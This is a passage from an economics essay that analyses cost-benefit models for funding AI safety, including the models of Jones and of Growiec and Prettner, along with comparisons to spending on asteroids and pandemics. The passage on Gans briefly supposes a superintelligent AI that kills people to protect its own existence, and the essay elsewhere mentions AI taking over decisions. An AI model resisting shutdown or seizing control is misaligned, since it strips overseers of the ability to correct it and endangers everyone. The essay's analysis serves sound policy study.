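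The program would also make smaller disasters less likely and protect people abroad, but none of these totals include those benefits. On the cautious inputs, a $1 trillion plan that achieved the same 0.1-point reduction in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worthwhile if several countries shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley would also accept a higher VSL for unpleasant deaths, citing British and EPA recommendations on cancer, though the surveys on cancer only weakly support this.

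They leave out future generations on purpose. Longtermists, people who are especially concerned about humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Governments that accepted this premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not tolerate it. A case based on what Americans alive today are themselves willing to pay avoids that problem and still supports spending far above current levels.

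### The $10 billion for AI

AI safety spending makes up about 3% of the itemized cost, and Shulman and Thornley do not estimate its effect separately. The money would pay for research on how to make powerful systems do what their developers intend, how those systems work, and which rules and institutions would help people develop them safely.

On the cautious inputs, each 0.1 points of risk reduction is worth $646 billion, so $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by:

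0.1 × 10/646 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

This is about 1 in 65,000, or 1/700 of the AI risk that Ord's figures imply for the decade. With the less cautious inputs, 0.0006 points would be enough.

Biodefense, which makes up 94% of the itemized cost, could be worth funding just to reduce the risk of another pandemic like COVID-19. That pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar one by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, compared with about $30 billion a year for the biodefense measures. The case for the AI spending depends entirely on forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe, though the spending would need to reduce that risk only slightly to be worthwhile.

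### From one program to a whole budget

A break-even calculation can show that $10 billion is worth spending, but not whether $100 billion would be better. Finding the best amount requires specifying how the risk falls as spending rises. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) builds a model to do this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, but Jones models it as a single chance that everyone dies.

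He starts with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by avoiding places where they might catch the virus, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He suggests that if a country would give up 4% of its output in response to the smaller risk, a similar amount could be reasonable for the larger one.

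The comparison shows that a rich country can make a sacrifice of this size quickly. As Jones acknowledges, it gives little guidance on the right amount, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the best response. It also doesn't show how much a similar sum would lower the risk from AI.

His second starting point is the VSL. At $10 million per death, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than yearly GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The amount can reasonably exceed a year's income because the risk is of losing the rest of one's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to between 5% and 6% of GDP a year.

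As in the earlier worked example, people would pay most of the $100,000 if they could spread the cost over several years, but only if the money removed the whole risk.

### The condition for the best level of spending

In the model, a representative person divides her income y between consumption c and spending x on safety. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. She chooses x to maximize:

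u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here V is the utility of her life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it to the present. She should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the extra safety it would buy. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* restates this in terms of the VSL. With a VSL of $10 million, spending should stop when one more dollar per person lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million.

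If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is the level that remains after the spending. The value of life is the discounted value of her later years, divided by a year's consumption. Without the effectiveness term, the formula is the same as the worked example's formula for removing a risk completely.

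Jones first tries low values for all three. An effectiveness of 0.01 means 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. With a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP. This is a rough guide, because effectiveness and the remaining risk change with the amount spent.

The full model therefore needs a curve that relates risk to spending:

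δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The starting risk is δ₀, the share that spending could remove is φ, and α controls how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger comes after ten years. Relative risk aversion is 2, and the value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. A 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger comes, so the model reduces the value of life to about 120 times consumption after discounting.

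No data determine the shape or steepness of the curve, so Jones tests a wide range of values.

### Jones's results

In the baseline, optimal annual spending is 15.8% of GDP, or about $4.4 trillion, for ten years. The table shows how the result varies when one input changes.

| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
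| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last case adds a future population as large as today's. Its members are newborns, so Jones values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Including them nearly doubles spending, which is already very large without them.

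He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was small or hard to reduce. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

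The average depends on the ranges. Treating every starting risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely assumes an average risk of 1%. Someone who thinks 0.01% is more realistic would find almost no support for large budgets in these runs.

The main claims have not changed since the March 2025 draft. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (January 2026) put that minimum at more than $310 billion a year and repeated the average of just over 8%. For comparison, Lashkari puts the share that the United States spends on limiting climate change at 0.6–1.2%.

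### Counting the cost for all ten years

The recommended budgets are larger than the model's own inputs justify. Jones calculates that eliminating the entire removable half of the baseline risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice that value, and eliminates only two-thirds of the removable half.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of time periods. The formula calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but weighs the benefit against only one year of lost consumption. A simpler check uses the baseline in Jones's August 2025 slides, where spending a year's GDP, $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. That is $34 million for each expected death avoided, more than three times the VSL in the model.

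If the model includes the cost of all ten years, the best level of spending falls to zero in the baseline. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to about 5%. In the simulations, some spending would be worthwhile in roughly one run in six, compared with two in three in the original.

Large budgets can still be worthwhile if the risk is higher. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. If the risk over the decade were 5%, the optimal amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. The $100,000 value of avoiding a 1% risk also still holds, because it doesn't depend on how effectively spending reduces risk.

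Once the full cost is counted, the two papers support different conclusions because they assume different effects from the same spending. Under Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, 20 times as much, although their program also covers nuclear war and pandemics. Even the $100 billion that Jones calls straightforward to justify would buy a reduction worth only about $41 billion under his baseline curve.

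The first measures against a neglected danger may work far better than later ones. If so, ten billion dollars for the most promising AI research could be an excellent investment, while several percent of GDP would be a waste. A curve based on the effect of spending a whole year's GDP can easily miss this difference. We can't tell from the published estimates how quickly the returns diminish, because neither paper measures the effect of any AI safety project.

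### Trading extinction risk for growth

Jones takes the development of AI as given and considers only how much to spend on safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner also consider whether to develop it. P(doom) is a common nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk would be acceptable in return for faster growth and how much a society should pay to avoid that risk, but they decline to estimate p(doom) itself.

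They compare two futures. In one, people stay in control and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the most important decisions. If its goals match people's interests, growth could rise to 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies at once. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses the future with the higher expected utility. The table gives results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column covers a different case, in which AI brings faster growth and then certain extinction at a known date.

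| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(The paper's text gives 0.0028% for the third row, but its own table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The acceptable risk falls sharply when relative risk aversion is above 1 because utility then has a ceiling. Once people are rich, even unlimited growth adds little to their wellbeing, while extinction eliminates it. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 more realistic. They conclude that society should pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of extinction and that it spends far too little on AI safety.

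How much consumption the planner would give up depends on how close people already are to the highest possible utility. The paper sets utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that ratio, someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. With relative risk aversion of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, and the planner in the fast-growing economy would give up 99.5% of all consumption forever to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction. With relative risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 19%.

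The larger figure conflicts with the evidence on the VSL because it implies that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Lashkari puts the usual value at about six times. Changing the survival minimum so that a year of life is worth six times consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The planner would then give up about a third of consumption forever to avoid a 1% risk. With growth of 30% a year, that sacrifice would set living standards back by less than a year and a half.

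Better health could make the planner accept even more risk. In an earlier paper that Jones summarizes in his slides, AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. With relative risk aversion of 1, people would accept a 33% chance of extinction, and with 2 or 3 they would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, people with relative risk aversion of 3 would accept about 25%. They would be trading one risk of death for another, and extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

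## How far the AI estimates can be trusted

For half a century, economists have measured how much people value small changes in their risk of death. To set a budget for AI safety, they also need to know how likely a catastrophe is and how much spending would reduce that likelihood, and they have almost no data on either.

### The probability is a judgment

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a discussion of the paper by Jones, compares AI to asteroids because both could kill everyone. Astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids by counting them and tracking their orbits, and they correct the estimate as they make further observations. In February 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth peaked at 3%, and astronomers soon decided that it was no longer a threat.

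No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones relies on, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, but the mean was above 10% because some people gave very high answers. Chevalier notes that some experts put the risk of extinction from AI as low as the risk from asteroids. The yearly chance of an asteroid strike is about 1 in 20,000 for one that causes a local disaster and 1 in 700,000 for one that might end civilization.

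When opinions differ this much, the method of combining them matters. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. If a program removes a fixed share of the risk, its expected benefit depends on the mean, and nearly all of the mean comes from the tenth expert. An agency that considered that expert mistaken would cut its estimate of the benefit by a factor of about 50.

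The survey also doesn't quite measure the chance that everyone dies within the next decade or two, which Jones's model needs. An existential catastrophe could leave people alive, and the VSL doesn't include the value of what they would lose.

With his other baseline inputs, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 0.24%, or about 2.4% if the cost of all ten years counts. Someone who believes the survey's 5% would support spending in both cases, but someone who believes the risk is 1% would support it only under the lower threshold.

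The economist Joshua Gans gives a reason to lower the probability. In the scenario he discusses, a superintelligent AI kills people because it expects them to threaten its existence. He argues that people keep developing AI because it is very valuable to them, which gives them little reason to threaten it. AI would have to stop being useful before it had this motive to kill.

Gans's argument covers only one route to catastrophe. A terrorist could use AI to design a virus no matter how valuable AI was to everyone else, and Gans wants more attention paid to misuse. People who value AI in general may still want to shut down or retrain a particular system. A system could also harm people while pursuing some other goal, even if no one threatened it.

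### The effect of spending is close to a guess

Jones considers the elasticity of 0.01 in his rough calculation a plausible minimum. The elasticity is 0.275 in his baseline solution and ranges from 0.058 to 0.701 in his other test cases.

The full model gives a much larger budget than the rough calculation mainly because it assumes that safety spending works better. The elasticity is zero when spending is zero and rises at first as spending grows, so the two assumptions should be compared at the same budget. At 1.8% of GDP, the budget that the rough calculation recommends, the full model's baseline curve implies an elasticity of about 0.058, nearly six times the 0.01 that the rough calculation assumes.

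The budget depends sharply on that assumption, as the table shows for a starting risk of 1%, half of which can be removed. The first two rows come from solving Jones's equation for values he did not report.

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0% |
| 16% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 50% (baseline) | 15.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

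The budget falls in the last row because removing most of the risk takes less money. No analyst could determine from evidence whether the true figure is 15% or 20%, yet one implies no spending and the other about $2 trillion a year. Counting the cost of all ten years would bring the budget to zero or close to it in every row.

Jones doesn't claim to know the exact amount. He told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That could well be true, but only if the first few billion dollars work much better than his baseline curve implies.

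Gans doubts that the money would buy much safety. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. He gives no reason for dismissing research on how to control AI systems. But if he is right, the main cost of safety would be lost economic growth, and a curve relating risk to research spending would describe the wrong policy.

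### From many small risks to one shared risk

Chevalier finds it hard to dispute that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but she objects to Jones's benchmarks. Neither COVID-19 nor the accidents used to estimate the usual VSL threatened extinction, so Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

On that assumption, a disease that is certain to kill 1% of the population is as bad as a 1% chance that everyone dies. Many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, because the survivors of the disease could rebuild and have children.

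The VSL formula gives a reason to use a higher value for extinction risks, because extinction leaves no heirs to inherit money. Suppose a person's utility is 100 if she lives, 20 if she dies and her family survives, and 0 if they all die. Extinction widens the gap between living and dying from 80 to 100, which raises her VSL by about 25%.

People might instead care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier points out that philosophers don't all agree that extinction is bad. But someone who sees no loss in the end of the species can still want to survive. Each person would pay for a small cut in her own risk of dying, and the total of those payments doesn't depend on whether the others would die at the same time.

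For large risks, adding up individual values gives too high a total. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, calculate that at the usual VSL, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion. That is nearly four times the present value of everything the country would produce in 40 years.

They propose a correction that treats deaths as equivalent to a lasting fall in everyone's consumption. They set the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption. With relative risk aversion of 2, the share of consumption that society would give up to prevent the death of a fraction ψ of the population is:

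7ψ/(1 + 7ψ)

This has the same form as the earlier worked example, with lifetime consumption in place of one year's. Because the model adds up people's utility, we can also read ψ as a chance of extinction.

| Fraction who would die, or chance of extinction | Proportional answer | Most that society would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 100% | 700% | 87.5% |

The $3,000 trillion figure is therefore a poor estimate of what society would pay to prevent certain extinction. But it gives little reason to doubt the estimates for a 1% risk, as long as people can spread the payments over their lives.

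### What the United States spends on asteroids

Chevalier compares these theoretical values with what a government has actually spent on a risk of extinction. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 meters or larger by 2020, but it provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier works out the value of life that this spending implies:

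1. The yearly chance of an asteroid that might end civilization is 1 in 700,000. The chance of a smaller one that could destroy a city is 1 in 20,000, and the United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. Together these give a yearly risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million.
2. She guesses that the American program has halved the risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000.
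3. Across 340 million people, the reduction prevents about 4,100 expected deaths.
4. At a generous estimate of $3 billion for the program, each death avoided costs about $0.75 million.

Jones's model uses $7.5 million for a life saved ten years from now, ten times as much.

The calculation assumes that a strike by a city-killing asteroid would kill all Americans. If such a strike killed 1% of them, the program would prevent only about 2,400 expected deaths, at a cost of $1.2 million each. The cost per death prevented would double again if the larger asteroids killed half the population rather than everyone.

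The $0.75 million is also an average cost. It equals the value of a life only if more money would keep buying safety at the same price. Otherwise, as with smoke detectors, it is only a minimum. But even if the next $3 billion only halved the remaining risk, each death avoided would cost about $1.5 million. Chevalier adds that the planners may have expected DART to work less well than it did, and that monitoring will cost more in the future. She still concludes that spending is probably low by the standards of the VSL.

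### Reasons for the low figure

One of Chevalier's explanations is that the public really considers extinction less costly than the sum of individual deaths. Yet people do seem to care about such risks in the polls she cites. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defense top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought the agency should not work on it. But respondents didn't have to name a price, and any price they gave for such a tiny risk would probably have been unreliable.

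She also explains weak public pressure by saying that people find low probabilities hard to understand. The long delay in funding the 2005 law fits this explanation better than it fits a considered decision that extinction matters little. Voters would have even more trouble judging whether the government spends enough on AI risk, because experts disagree about the probability. Chevalier observed in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up spending on asteroids in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

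Governments may also hope that others will pay. A country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but it can't keep protection from extinction to itself. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States does, roughly in line with its lower VSL, and other countries spend hardly anything.

Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, so their program passes a cost-benefit test even if other countries benefit without paying. But the benefit would shrink if other countries responded by taking more risk. Chevalier argues that poorer countries in particular may want the immediate gains from AI if the United States restricts it. If other countries' responses undid half of the program's effect, the cautious estimate of the benefit would fall from $646 billion to $323 billion, less than the $400 billion cost.

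### Averting several catastrophes at once

A government that spends several percent of GDP on AI safety still has to deal with pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Martin and Pindyck show in their earlier paper that a government can't judge such large projects separately, even if the dangers are unrelated.

In one of their examples, relative risk aversion is 3. Society would give up 60% of its consumption to avert catastrophe A and 20% to avert catastrophe B. Averting A would cost 20% of consumption, and averting B would cost 10%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test alone, but society would give up only 61.7% to avert both. Once it has averted A, averting B is worth about 4% of consumption, less than the 10% cost, so it should avert only A.

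To find the best combination, they convert benefits and costs from shares of consumption into utility. If B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of averting the two catastrophes and K₂ is the cost of averting the second, it is worth averting both only if:

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

This condition includes the benefit of averting the first catastrophe but not the cost. The benefit matters because, with one threat removed, people can expect to be richer in the future. A further loss of consumption would then hurt them less, so they would give up less to prevent it.

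Choosing the most attractive project first and then adding others can also fail to find the best plan. In another example with three catastrophes, the best single project is to avert the first, but the best plan averts only the other two. A further example uses illustrative figures for seven dangers, none of them AI. Averting any one of them is worth more than it costs, but the best plan leaves out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe if relative risk aversion is 2. If it is 4, the plan includes the climate catastrophe and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

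The problem disappears when the combined projects are small. Shulman and Thornley's program would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of GDP, so a government can reasonably judge it in isolation, which it can't do with a budget of 8% or 16% of GDP.

Other dangers can raise or lower the value of AI safety. In the 2019 paper by Martin and Pindyck, the risk of economic slumps accounts for about 40% of what society would give up to avert pandemics, because people value safety more when they may become poorer. Other extinction risks have the opposite effect. If there were a 10% chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone soon after the danger from AI had passed, surviving AI would be worth about 10% less.

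### The benefits that AI might bring

Anyone deciding whether to slow or stop AI has to count what people would lose. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use it for as long as it likes and then stop.

Another year of use adds 10% to consumption and puts a year of life at risk with a probability of 1%, for every year to come. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption:

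value of a year of life < growth rate / yearly risk = 10%/1% = 10

In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. The ratio rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on relative risk aversion.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
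| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit falls from 10 to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever its risk aversion. Jones says these risks are "completely made up". Since the result changes from 40 years of use to none when the risk changes, the model is of little use for deciding how long to use the AI without a better estimate of that risk.

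Longer lives could justify taking more risk than higher consumption would. Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years, and AI would extend that to another 80 years with the same consumption each year. If she values every year equally, she would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death. If she discounts future years at 3% a year, she would accept up to about 23%.

That is a choice between using AI now and never using it, but a government might instead wait until AI is safer. About 3 million Americans die each year, so if AI would halve death rates, a year's delay would mean up to 1.5 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or about 0.45% of the population. Judged by deaths alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.45 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if we counted years of life, because most people who die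 are old. Counting the economic growth lost to the delay would raise the threshold.

People would also disagree about the risk because they have different amounts to gain. With relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption. She would want to use the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%, while the average American would refuse. A worker can turn down a dangerous job, but everyone faces the same risk of extinction, including people who never agreed to it.
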